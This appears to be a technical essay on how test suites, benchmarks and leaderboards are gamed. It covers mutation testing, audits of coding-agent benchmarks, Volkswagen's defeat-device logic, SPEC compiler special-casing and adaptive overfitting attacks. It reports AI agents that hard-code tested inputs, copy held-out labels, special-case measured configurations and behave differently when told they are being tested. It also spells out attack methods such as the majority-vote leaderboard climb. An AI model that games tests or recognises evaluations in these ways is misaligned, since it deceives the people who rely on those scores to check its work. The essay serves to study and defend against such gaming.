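A high mutation score is direct evidence only that a suite catches mutants. Inferring that the suite also catches other errors requires two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write programs that are correct or nearly correct. The *coupling effect* is that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) as a way to save work in testing.

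Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out the reasoning in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let P be the program under test and Φ a set of programs close to it. Assume the competent programmer hypothesis, that either P or some program in Φ is correct. Suppose also that P passes all the tests, and that every program in Φ that isn't equivalent to P gives a different answer from P on at least one test. Then P must be correct. If it were wrong, some program Q in Φ would be correct, so Q would not be equivalent to P and would differ from it on at least one test. But P passes that test, so both would give the same right answer, which is a contradiction.

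In practice Φ is far too large to check, so testers use only the mutants with a single change and rely on the coupling effect for the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that this is enough for some restricted kinds of program, such as decision tables, which are grids that list which actions to take under which conditions. If the correct program is a table with the same conditions and actions, and certain other requirements hold, then tests that kill the single-entry mutants prove the whole table correct. They had only experimental evidence for FORTRAN, a general programming language.

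A program that passes such a test is, in their words, either correct or "pathological", which means roughly that no competent programmer who understood the task wrote it. The leap-year lookup table is pathological in this sense. Correcting it takes a rewrite, so no program close to it is correct.

To find out how badly the method could do, they also ran a "beat the system" experiment. An expert who knew the errors in 11 faulty programs looked for tests that would kill every mutant and still let the faulty program pass. The expert succeeded for 5 of the 25 errors. By their account, branch analysis would have caught only 8 of the 25, far fewer than mutation. But the expert was choosing tests for fixed programs, whose errors were already known from the testing literature, whereas a coding agent usually writes the program and the tests are fixed.

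### Mutants and real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether the coupling effect holds for 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared a test suite that missed it with the same suite after one test was added or strengthened to expose it. If the fault is coupled to some mutants, the second suite should kill mutants that the first left alive.

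This happened for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed better mutation tools, such as ones that swap the arguments of a function call. The remaining 17%, or 63 faults, had no obvious counterpart among mutants. In 37 of these the algorithm itself was wrong, and 7 came from extra code that the developers later had to delete, including code for special cases. Test gaming tends to produce both kinds of fault, since a lookup table is a wrong algorithm and a patch that special-cases the tested input is extra code.

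Just and colleagues also compared suites written by test-generation tools. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real fault, and for four of the five programs this link was significantly stronger than the link with statement coverage. The mutation score is therefore the better measure, but it is coarse. Added tests that left coverage unchanged each killed two more mutants on average, and the study used about 230,000 mutants, or some 640 for each fault. Missing a real fault may therefore lower the score by only about a third of a percentage point, so a suite that scores 95% could still miss many real faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that included some of the same researchers, later proposed *probabilistic coupling*, which estimates the probability that tests that meet a goal, such as killing a mutant, will also expose a given fault.

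### When the author aims at the tests

The case against relying on these scores for a coding agent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence that links the scores to false acceptance comes from people who were trying to write correct code.
2. An author that someone has selected for passing tests may write wrong programs of a different kind.
3. A high score therefore doesn't limit how often the suite accepts that author's wrong programs.

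A simple bound makes the step to the conclusion exact. Let *s* be the suite's mutation score on a correct program, with each non-equivalent mutant counted equally. Suppose that no wrong program makes up more than *k* times as large a share of the author's wrong programs as it does of the mutants. Then the share of the author's wrong programs that the suite accepts is at most

$$k\,(1-s).$$

With a score of 99% and *k* equal to 5, the bound is 5%. But if the author writes even one wrong program that the mutation tool can't produce, no finite *k* satisfies the condition, so there is no bound. Most ordinary bugs aren't exact mutants either. For those we have to rely on the coupling effect, and the results on real faults suggest that it usually holds. There is no comparable evidence for programs written to pass the tests.

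The mutation score is even less useful when it is computed on the submitted program. Deleting each line of the four-line lookup table, reversing each answer, changing each `==` to `!=` and moving each year by one gives 16 mutants. If a missing answer counts as a failure, the original four tests kill all 16, so they score 100% on the lookup table, compared with 67% on the correct function. Their statement coverage of the lookup table is also 100%. Whoever writes the code therefore has some control over both scores, even without changing the tests.

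The second premise is the questionable one, because selection for passing also favours authors who write correct code. How often models submit gamed programs is an empirical question, but the score provides no guarantee even for a model that rarely does so.

### Letting models write the wrong programs

If ordinary mutants are too unlike the errors that matter, a tester can look for better ones. The bound above shows why this could work, since a wider pool of wrong programs can include the author's errors. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for programming-competition problems in *HARDTESTGEN*. They asked GPT-4o to describe flawed solutions to each problem, think of situations in which those solutions would fail, and write code to generate inputs for those situations. Correct programs by human contestants supplied the expected outputs. Combined with tests whose inputs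 came from simpler methods, these tests form HardTests, which covers 26,600 problems.

One of their examples is the task of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program can retrace the path from each node separately. On random trees the paths are short, so it finishes in time. On a tree that is one long chain, the work grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the program exceeds the time limit. Random tests would seldom contain such a chain, but someone thinking about the slow program would think of it at once.

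The table shows how many of the programs that passed were correct, according to the competitions' own judging systems or official tests. Qwen2.5-Coder is a family of small coding models. The human programs came from a separate sample of problems.

| Who wrote the programs | Without the inputs aimed at flawed solutions | With them | With them, hardest problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 79% | 56% |
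| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 73% | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 93% | 82% |
| Human contestants | 77% | 79% | 64% |

The aimed inputs helped most with the weakest model. He et al. observe that weaker programmers more often write programs that give right answers too slowly, which is the flaw their prompt targets. The method therefore works well on errors that the test writer anticipates. On the hardest problems, between 18% and 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong, even though nobody had optimised any of these programs against the tests.

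Other tools use mutants to guide the model. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one that repeatedly gives a model feedback from mutation testing and asks it for better tests. It reached mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of Java exercises. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) applies mutation-guided generation at a large company. But when mutants have guided how the tests were written, the mutation score is no longer an independent check on them. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compared models on real faults in competition programs. All of them struggled with the harder faults and did much worse than human experts, though today's models are far stronger.

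Including wrong programs written by a model makes a test suite's score informative about more authors. The score still isn't a bound for every author, because an attacker may be stronger than the model that wrote those programs.

### Audits of agent benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers screened in 2024 to remove unfair ones. OpenAI later audited 138 of them, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that 82 of the 138, or 59.4%, were seriously flawed. A task with a broken test is more likely to end up in the audited group, so the rate doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 tasks found to be flawed make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

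Some of the audited tests also reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For one task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

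A model can pass a test like that if it has seen the answer. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. On a Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes in its written reasoning. The models couldn't see the tests during the task, but their training data contained part of what the tests checked.

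*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for false acceptances on the same benchmark, using 49 tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. An attacker model received the task, the tests that a fix must pass and the start of the reference fix, and tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem. A second model wrote small programs that ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs and compared the results.

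With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the suite. Some of the patches may be valid alternatives. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs that the task description covers. Other patches were clearly fakes, such as a Django patch that sets the required security variables only for the file names that appear in the test.

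Adding tests to block such patches was hard. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests and ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the reference because of mistakes such as a wrong import path or a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. These tests would have rejected correct work if added to the benchmark. Running every new test on the reference catches these faulty tests, but a test that passes may still let the fake patch through. In one run that skipped this check, a model acting as judge declared 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A newer model might write better tests than Sonnet 4, but they would still need to be run.

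Large manual repairs leave gaps too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks in the repaired version and got a wrong patch accepted on 23. One of these was supposed to rewrite database queries, but consisted of a table with 16 entries for the queries in the tests.

Wrong code seems to pass less often in ordinary submissions than under deliberate attack. On DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark, a single attempt at each attack broke 9 of 112 tasks (8%), while a check of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%). Rajan treats the second figure as a lower bound, since a patch counted as wrong only if it differed from the reference on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed that it was wrong. *TestJack*, which uses different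 runs and a different rule for what counts as wrong, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. These estimates are so far apart that even the average rate of false acceptance on current benchmarks is uncertain.

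## Volkswagen's engine software and benchmark-specific compilers: products that recognise the test

Coverage and mutation scores are informative only if a program behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected when the car was on a test bench and kept pollution within the legal limit only then. Scientific American reported that Volkswagen had admitted the software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

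### How the software recognised a test

Regulators tested new models on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The car follows a published curve of speed against time. The main US test cycle, FTP-75, imitates city driving with frequent stops, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Because the curve is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but carmakers also know in advance exactly how the car will move.

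Carmakers had a reason to use this knowledge. Recirculating some of a diesel engine's exhaust reduces its nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites a New York State complaint alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

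They reconstructed the detection logic from the engine controller's software:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the temperatures and air pressure are compatible with a test. Almost any ordinary start qualifies, and the car begins in test mode.
2. Once the car has passed a set speed, the software tracks the time *t* since then and the distance *d* driven.
3. It stores several profiles, each with a lower curve *L* and an upper curve *U*. A drive fits profile *i* as long as

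$$L_i(t) \le d(t) \le U_i(t).$$

4. The first time the distance falls outside these limits, the software rules out that profile for the rest of the drive.
5. When it has ruled out every profile, it switches to road mode, with different settings for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation.

A driver averaging 110 km/h on a motorway covers more than 18 km in ten minutes, further than the whole 31-minute FTP-75 cycle. Several of the stored profiles closely followed official cycles.

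The detector didn't have to be accurate, because mistaking a real drive for a test only meant that the car ran cleanly for a while. The opposite mistake could have exposed the scheme, so the software treated every drive as a test until it had evidence otherwise. General Motors had done something similar in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the engine ran a dirtier fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine.

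Volkswagen's detector became more elaborate over time. The versions from 2005 and 2006 had no distance profiles, those from May 2007 had five, and later ones had seven and then ten. Some software for the Passat, dated December 2014, also monitored the steering wheel. A car on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so the software treated turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second as evidence of a real drive. By then, California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports that prosecutors alleged Volkswagen presented a 2014 update as a fix when its purpose was to detect tests more accurately.

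### Searching the firmware

Bosch, which supplied the engine controllers, had documented the detection logic in its technical manuals as the "acoustic condition". Car enthusiasts trade these manuals online, and Contag and colleagues used them to find the matching machine code. They found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and that the carmakers then enabled it and set its parameters.

They then built a tool, CurveDiff, to search other firmware images, which are copies of the software installed in a controller. It looks for code that reads a value from each of two curves, using the same time as input, and compares both values with the distance driven. It then checks whether a published test cycle fits between the two curves. Analysing an image took less than two minutes on average.

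CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 images and flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of them (44%). In 333 of the 406, at least one profile was active. For 247, Contag and colleagues also confirmed automatically that the result of the check changed the exhaust recirculation settings. The images came from Volkswagen's repair portal and tuning sites, so 44% is not an estimate of the share of cars affected.

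CurveDiff can't find a device that works differently. Contag and colleagues found a simpler one by hand in a Fiat 500X. The car has a catalyst that stores NOx and must be purged regularly, which uses fuel. The software purged the catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the European test lasts only about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. A timer arguably doesn't detect a test, but it has the same effect if every test is short.

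### Measuring on the road

Measurements outside the laboratory led to the discovery of Volkswagen's cheating. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, in cities and on hills in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard and another 5 to 20 times, though both met the standard on a dynamometer. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies these two cars as Volkswagens.

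Higher NOx emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating, because hard driving raises emissions even in cars without cheating software. The third car usually met the standard but exceeded it about tenfold on hills. Cold starts can't explain the two Volkswagens' higher road emissions, however, because the road tests began with warm engines, which pollute less.

Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers had designed the software to recognise the published test cycles. One engineer warned colleagues in May 2006 that the function was pure "cycle-beating" and couldn't be used in the US. That November, after a briefing on the software, a supervisor decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

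Diesels from other carmakers also commonly had high emissions on the road. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, according to the University of Michigan. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Those carmakers mostly didn't hide their software and argued that legal exemptions covered it, such as the one for protecting the engine from damage.

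### Europe's road test

European regulators were working on a road test before the scandal broke. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the California study, compiled data on 15 diesel cars over 97 road trips and 6,400 km, much of it from members of the European Commission's working group on the new test (ICCT, 2014). Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass this Real Driving Emissions test as well as a laboratory one. The car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on rural roads and on motorways. Traffic varies between trips, so software can't match the drive to a single speed curve.

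The road test covers only specified ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and its rules initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx. Roadside measurements have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under these rules than from earlier ones. The improvement is real, but it could come from better exhaust treatment, and it doesn't show how the cars behave outside the permitted ranges.

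Software can exploit such ranges, as a legal case about older Volkswagens shows. The update meant to remove the original cheat kept exhaust recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C, and the old laboratory test ran between 20 and 30 °C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this temperature window was itself a defeat device, permissible only under a narrow exemption. Such software doesn't need to detect the test, because every laboratory test falls inside the window. The same method would work at the edges of the road test's permitted ranges, so regulators should look for it there.

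### An optimisation for one benchmark

A similar problem arises when companies measure computer speed. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit organisation that publishes benchmark programs and manufacturers' results on them. Its CPU 2017 suites contain 43 benchmarks, which SPEC distributes as source code. A manufacturer translates them into machine code with a compiler of its choice, runs them and reports the times. One benchmark, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into web pages and other formats.

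In 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk with an optimisation of narrow applicability. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reprints the ruling. SPEC attached a note to the affected results and stopped publishing new ones that used the optimisation. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the ruling affected more than 2,600 results and that the optimisation could have raised the overall integer score by 9%.

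ServeTheHome compared one of these results with one from a newer, faster Intel processor and a compiler without the optimisation. The newer machine was faster on nine of the ten benchmarks and slower on xalancbmk. The machines differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than testing one car in two places, but the xalancbmk result is hard to explain without the optimisation.

Unlike Volkswagen's cars in their tests, the benchmark ran as measured. SPEC checks the outputs, and the program produced correct ones in less time. The false acceptance concerned the broader property that buyers use the score to predict, which is how fast their own programs will run.

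### When is an optimisation general enough?

SPEC's rules for the 2017 suites require an optimisation to improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suites (SPEC, 2020). Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, because anyone can rename variables or add unused functions in the xalancbmk benchmark to make endless new programs that the same optimisation speeds up. A very strict reading would rule out legitimate work, since compiler writers study benchmarks to find optimisations that help many programs, and xalancbmk is based on real software with its own users. SPEC acknowledges that it is sometimes hard to tell which optimisations are legitimate.

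The suites that SPEC (2026) released in May 2026 have a more detailed rule. An optimisation counts as a "benchmark special" if, for example, the name of a SPEC program triggers it, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. SPEC clears an optimisation if it speeds up a piece of an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. If an optimisation meets both conditions or neither, SPEC applies further criteria that it calls subjective, such as whether the optimisation's preconditions would reasonably occur in a real program.

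A company can game the speed condition too, because it needs only one qualifying program and can search through thousands for one that happens to benefit. Enforcement therefore still requires judgement and access to the evidence. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, but it uses peer review, and any member can demand the files behind a published result. Many members compete with one another, which gives them a reason to check each other's results.

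### What makes the trick possible

Both tests were fixed and public, and both differed in detectable ways from real use. A simple inequality shows why the difference matters. Let *B* be the set of conditions in which a product misbehaves. Let *T(B)* be the probability that a test falls in that set, and *U(B)* the probability that an occasion of real use does. Then

$$U(B) \le T(B) + \Delta,$$

where Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that testing and use give to any set of conditions the product can sense. If the two are indistinguishable, Δ is 0, and if the product can always tell them apart, Δ is 1. For Volkswagen's cars *T(B)* was about 0 and Δ was close to 1, so a perfect test record was compatible with misbehaviour on nearly every real drive.

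Varying the test conditions lowers Δ, but only for the conditions that the tester thinks to vary. Random speed curves would have defeated the stored profiles but not the steering check. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced extra evaluations to look for defeat devices. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions control by testing the vehicle.

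Measuring a random sample of real use goes further and can bring Δ close to 0, as long as the product can't detect the instruments. If a car exceeds the NOx limit on one trip in ten, the chance that 30 random trips include no violation is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. For software, testers also need a way to tell whether the output is correct. An instrument can measure NOx on any trip, but when a program runs on a new input, often nobody knows the right answer.

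An inspector doesn't need to reproduce the trigger, but does need to know what to look for. CurveDiff found distance profiles and would have missed a timer. Disclosure makes the inspector's job easier. US rules require manufacturers to list and justify every device that adjusts emissions control, so an unlisted one is already a violation (ICCT, 2016). However, Volkswagen's cars passed certification under those rules for years.

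Penalties deter only an author who expects to be caught and cares about being punished, so they can't deter a search algorithm such as GenProg. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the scheme involved about 590,000 cars in the US, so the penalties came to about $7,300 per car. If the company had put the chance of discovery at one in twenty, the expected penalty would have been about $365 per car.

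The prediction is that when correct behaviour is difficult or has drawbacks and tests are recognisable, an author under pressure to pass will tend to produce programs that behave correctly only in tests. This also applies when the program itself recognises the test, as with a language model that behaves differently when told it is being tested. The prediction also implies that making a test more like real use will at first raise failure rates, because the test will start to detect existing misbehaviour.

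## Leaderboards: hidden tests that can be queried many times

Volkswagen's engineers could store the test cycles because regulators had published them. Keeping the tests secret prevents that, and also prevents an author from copying the expected outputs into a table. But an author who can submit many times learns something about the hidden tests from each score. In *adaptive overfitting*, the author bases each new submission on earlier scores, and the submissions come to fit that test set better than they fit the task.

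Researchers have studied this mostly in machine-learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle. Contestants train a model on examples that come with the correct answers, called labels, then submit predicted labels for a second set of examples. Kaggle scores some of these predictions immediately and shows the result on a public leaderboard. The rest count only towards a private ranking, which decides the winner.

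### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a contestant can climb a public leaderboard without a model. Suppose the leaderboard uses *n* hidden yes-or-no labels. The attack has four steps:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Discard the lists that got fewer than half the answers right.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

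A random list gets half the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). The lists that survive step 3 average about 0.4/√*n* above one half, which is 50.6% when *n* is 4,000. A single vote that is right 50.6% of the time is nearly worthless, but the lists are independent, so a majority of several hundred is right noticeably more often. As long as the false gain is small, it is roughly

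$$0.23\sqrt{k/n}.$$

The table shows the expected scores with 4,000 hidden labels. For comparison, it includes the score of the best single list, which a contestant could pick without combining lists.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

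The true accuracy stays at 50% throughout. In a simulation by Blum and Hardt with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them used for the leaderboard, the final list was no better than chance on the other 8,000. Picking the best of *k* lists produces a false gain that grows only as √(log *k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of leaderboard labels, so most of the false gain comes from combining lists.

Rounding the scores doesn't help much against the majority vote. Blum and Hardt proved that this attack still gains on the order of √(*k*/*n*) when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points here. Rounding does stop a cruder attack, in which the contestant changes one answer at a time and watches the score move by 1/4,000. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places and relied mainly on limiting how often contestants could submit.

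### Reporting only real improvements

The attack exploits score differences too small to reflect the quality of a submission. Blum and Hardt's defence, the *Ladder*, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can improve only about a hundred times, however many times the contestant submits. This limits the number of possible sequences of replies, and therefore the number of different submissions those replies could lead to. The usual statistical bounds for submissions fixed in advance can then cover all of them at once.

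For a suitable margin, Blum and Hardt proved that the best score on the leaderboard stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. The error is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

whatever strategy the contestant uses. Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, the Ladder needs no cap on submissions. They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even for submissions fixed in advance.

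The Ladder's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of about 22 percentage points, twice what the majority vote gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder did much better in their simulation, where the attack gained no more than picking the best of *k* random lists would, but that version chose its margin with a significance test, which the proof doesn't cover. The Ladder also had little effect on honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, it changed only a few places in the top ten.

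A contestant with several accounts gets several sets of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a coding agent that runs many sessions in parallel and pools the results.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence for analysts who have their own training data and want to check their findings on a held-out set. Its algorithm, *Thresholdout*, compares the results on the two datasets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy replies, it stops answering. It also adds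 noise to the threshold, so that no single held-out example has much influence on the replies.

In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated random labels and 10,000 attributes unrelated to them. An analyst chose the 500 attributes that seemed most predictive, checking each against 10,000 held-out examples, and built a classifier from them. The classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. This false gain disappeared when the analyst could use the held-out examples only through Thresholdout. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

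Thresholdout can accurately answer a number of adaptive queries exponential in *n*, as long as the number that overfit the training data grows more slowly than *n*². Its constants are even worse than the Ladder's. The theorem requires about 1.7 million held-out examples to keep 1,000 answers accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one overfitting query. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires.

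Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no efficient algorithm can use a hidden test of *n* examples to answer every query accurately when there are more than about *n*² arbitrary adaptive queries. An earlier proof by Hardt and Ullman had put the limit at about *n*³. Both proofs assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Efficient algorithms could already answer roughly *n*² queries, so the limit is nearly exact. If each example has on the order of *n*² attributes, the limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

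The attack in the proof uses a technique for tracing pirated films. A distributor puts different marks in each customer's copy, then uses the marks in a pirated copy to identify which customers leaked it. Similarly, the analyst designs queries whose answers reveal which examples are in the hidden set, then submits a query for which those examples are unrepresentative. The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid the limit because they have weaker guarantees. The Ladder tracks only the best submission, and Thresholdout stops answering after too many queries that overfit.

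### What happened on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had overfitted the public labels, their public scores would have risen while their private scores stalled. In nearly all the competitions, the two rose together. The largest competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top tenth of submissions. In another large competition, the top submissions scored about one percentage point lower on the private labels than on the public ones.

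Most of the exceptions had either very small test sets (one had only 90 public examples) or a non-random split between public and private data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. Their most sensitive statistical test did find more gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

Researchers have offered several explanations:

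- Contestants may behave as if they were using a Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who only checks whether a submission beats the previous best ignores most of the information in the scores.
- Models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, when independent errors would give 62%. Testing many similar models is less risky than testing equally many unrelated ones.
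- Many tasks have more than two possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, showed that this makes the hidden labels harder to fit from scores alone.
- Successful methods are short to describe, which leaves little room for details of the test set.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested the last explanation with AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only its score on hidden validation data. A second agent then received a description of the method in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and had to rebuild the model from the training data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the second agent's performance was within 5% of the first's or better. Agents that learned only whether each model beat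 the previous best did as well as those that saw full scores.

None of these agents overfitted noticeably. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score exceeded the true score by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The Kaggle results are reassuring about accidental overfitting, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate gaming. The private ranking decides the winner, so a contestant gains only a temporary place on the leaderboard from a falsely high public score. That incentive does not restrain an automated search. *AIRA_2* (2026), on research agents that attempt Kaggle-style tasks, reports that using the same validation set to guide a search and to choose the winner leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It also attributes the problem to bugs that inflate scores and to agents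 that game the metrics they report. In a study of automated tuning, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of runs and some in the rest.

### Programs instead of labels

A hidden test suite that returns a pass rate works much like a leaderboard, with tests in place of labelled examples. The majority-vote attack doesn't apply directly, because program outputs are rarely yes or no. A random guess at a sorted list or a compiled program almost never passes, and a vote among random programs would pass no more often. Kaggle contestants can also see the test inputs, whereas the author of a program usually can't.

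But the program itself sees each input when the test runs, and can treat different inputs differently. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) describes an attack that uses this. The submitter divides the possible inputs into many equally common groups, by size for instance, and pairs the groups up. For each pair, the submitter enters a program that does better than usual on one group and equally worse on the other. If this program outscores the ordinary one, the first group is more common in the hidden suite, so a single bit of feedback per submission is enough. The final program favours the more common group in every pair. Its average performance in real use is unchanged, but its score rises by an amount on the order of √(*k*/*n*), as with the majority vote.

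Gallego also looked for such behaviour in practice. Three language models wrote programs for a graphics processor on 22 tasks, and a simple search kept each new version that ran faster on a few measured configurations. Nobody asked the models to game the measurements. Of the 53 programs that became clearly faster, 16 failed to show a similar gain on a configuration held back until the end. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware, but most of the others handled the measured cases specially. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran eight times faster than the original when a parameter equalled 2, its value in every measured case, but 10% slower when the parameter equalled 3. The models received detailed results for each configuration, which gave them more information than a single score would.

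Test suites for code are more vulnerable than Kaggle's labels for two other reasons. They often have tens or hundreds of tests, while Kaggle's public sets have thousands of examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how its attempts score, may run very many attempts against one suite. A slightly inflated score also matters more for code, because a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs may be unusable, while a one-point error hardly affects a ranking of classifiers.

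### Agents under pressure to raise a public score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what agents do when a user keeps asking for a higher score. They adapted 34 Kaggle competitions and ran 13 agents three times on each, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded an improvement. The agent's workspace contained the public labels, but a private set stayed hidden.

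The agents exploited the public labels in 403 runs (30%), and at least once on every task. They mostly copied the labels into their answers or trained on them. This differs from adaptive overfitting, which uses only scores, but a user who watches only the public score can't tell the two apart. In a smaller trial on census data, all ten runs reached 100% public accuracy, while private accuracy averaged about 81%. On a task of locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 had a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

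Agents that did better on the private data also tended to exploit the public labels more often. In a follow-up with four of the agents on three tasks, the agents first exploited the labels in round 20 on average when the user was polite and in round 4 when the user was insistent. An explicit instruction not to use the public labels cut the share of exploiting runs from 100% (twelve runs) to 8.3% (one run). A milder reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test reduced it to 75%.

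This and the results of Bertran and colleagues suggest that access to the answers currently matters far more than the number of scores an agent sees. Removing the labels from the workspace would have prevented the copying, whatever the user demanded.

### How long a hidden suite lasts

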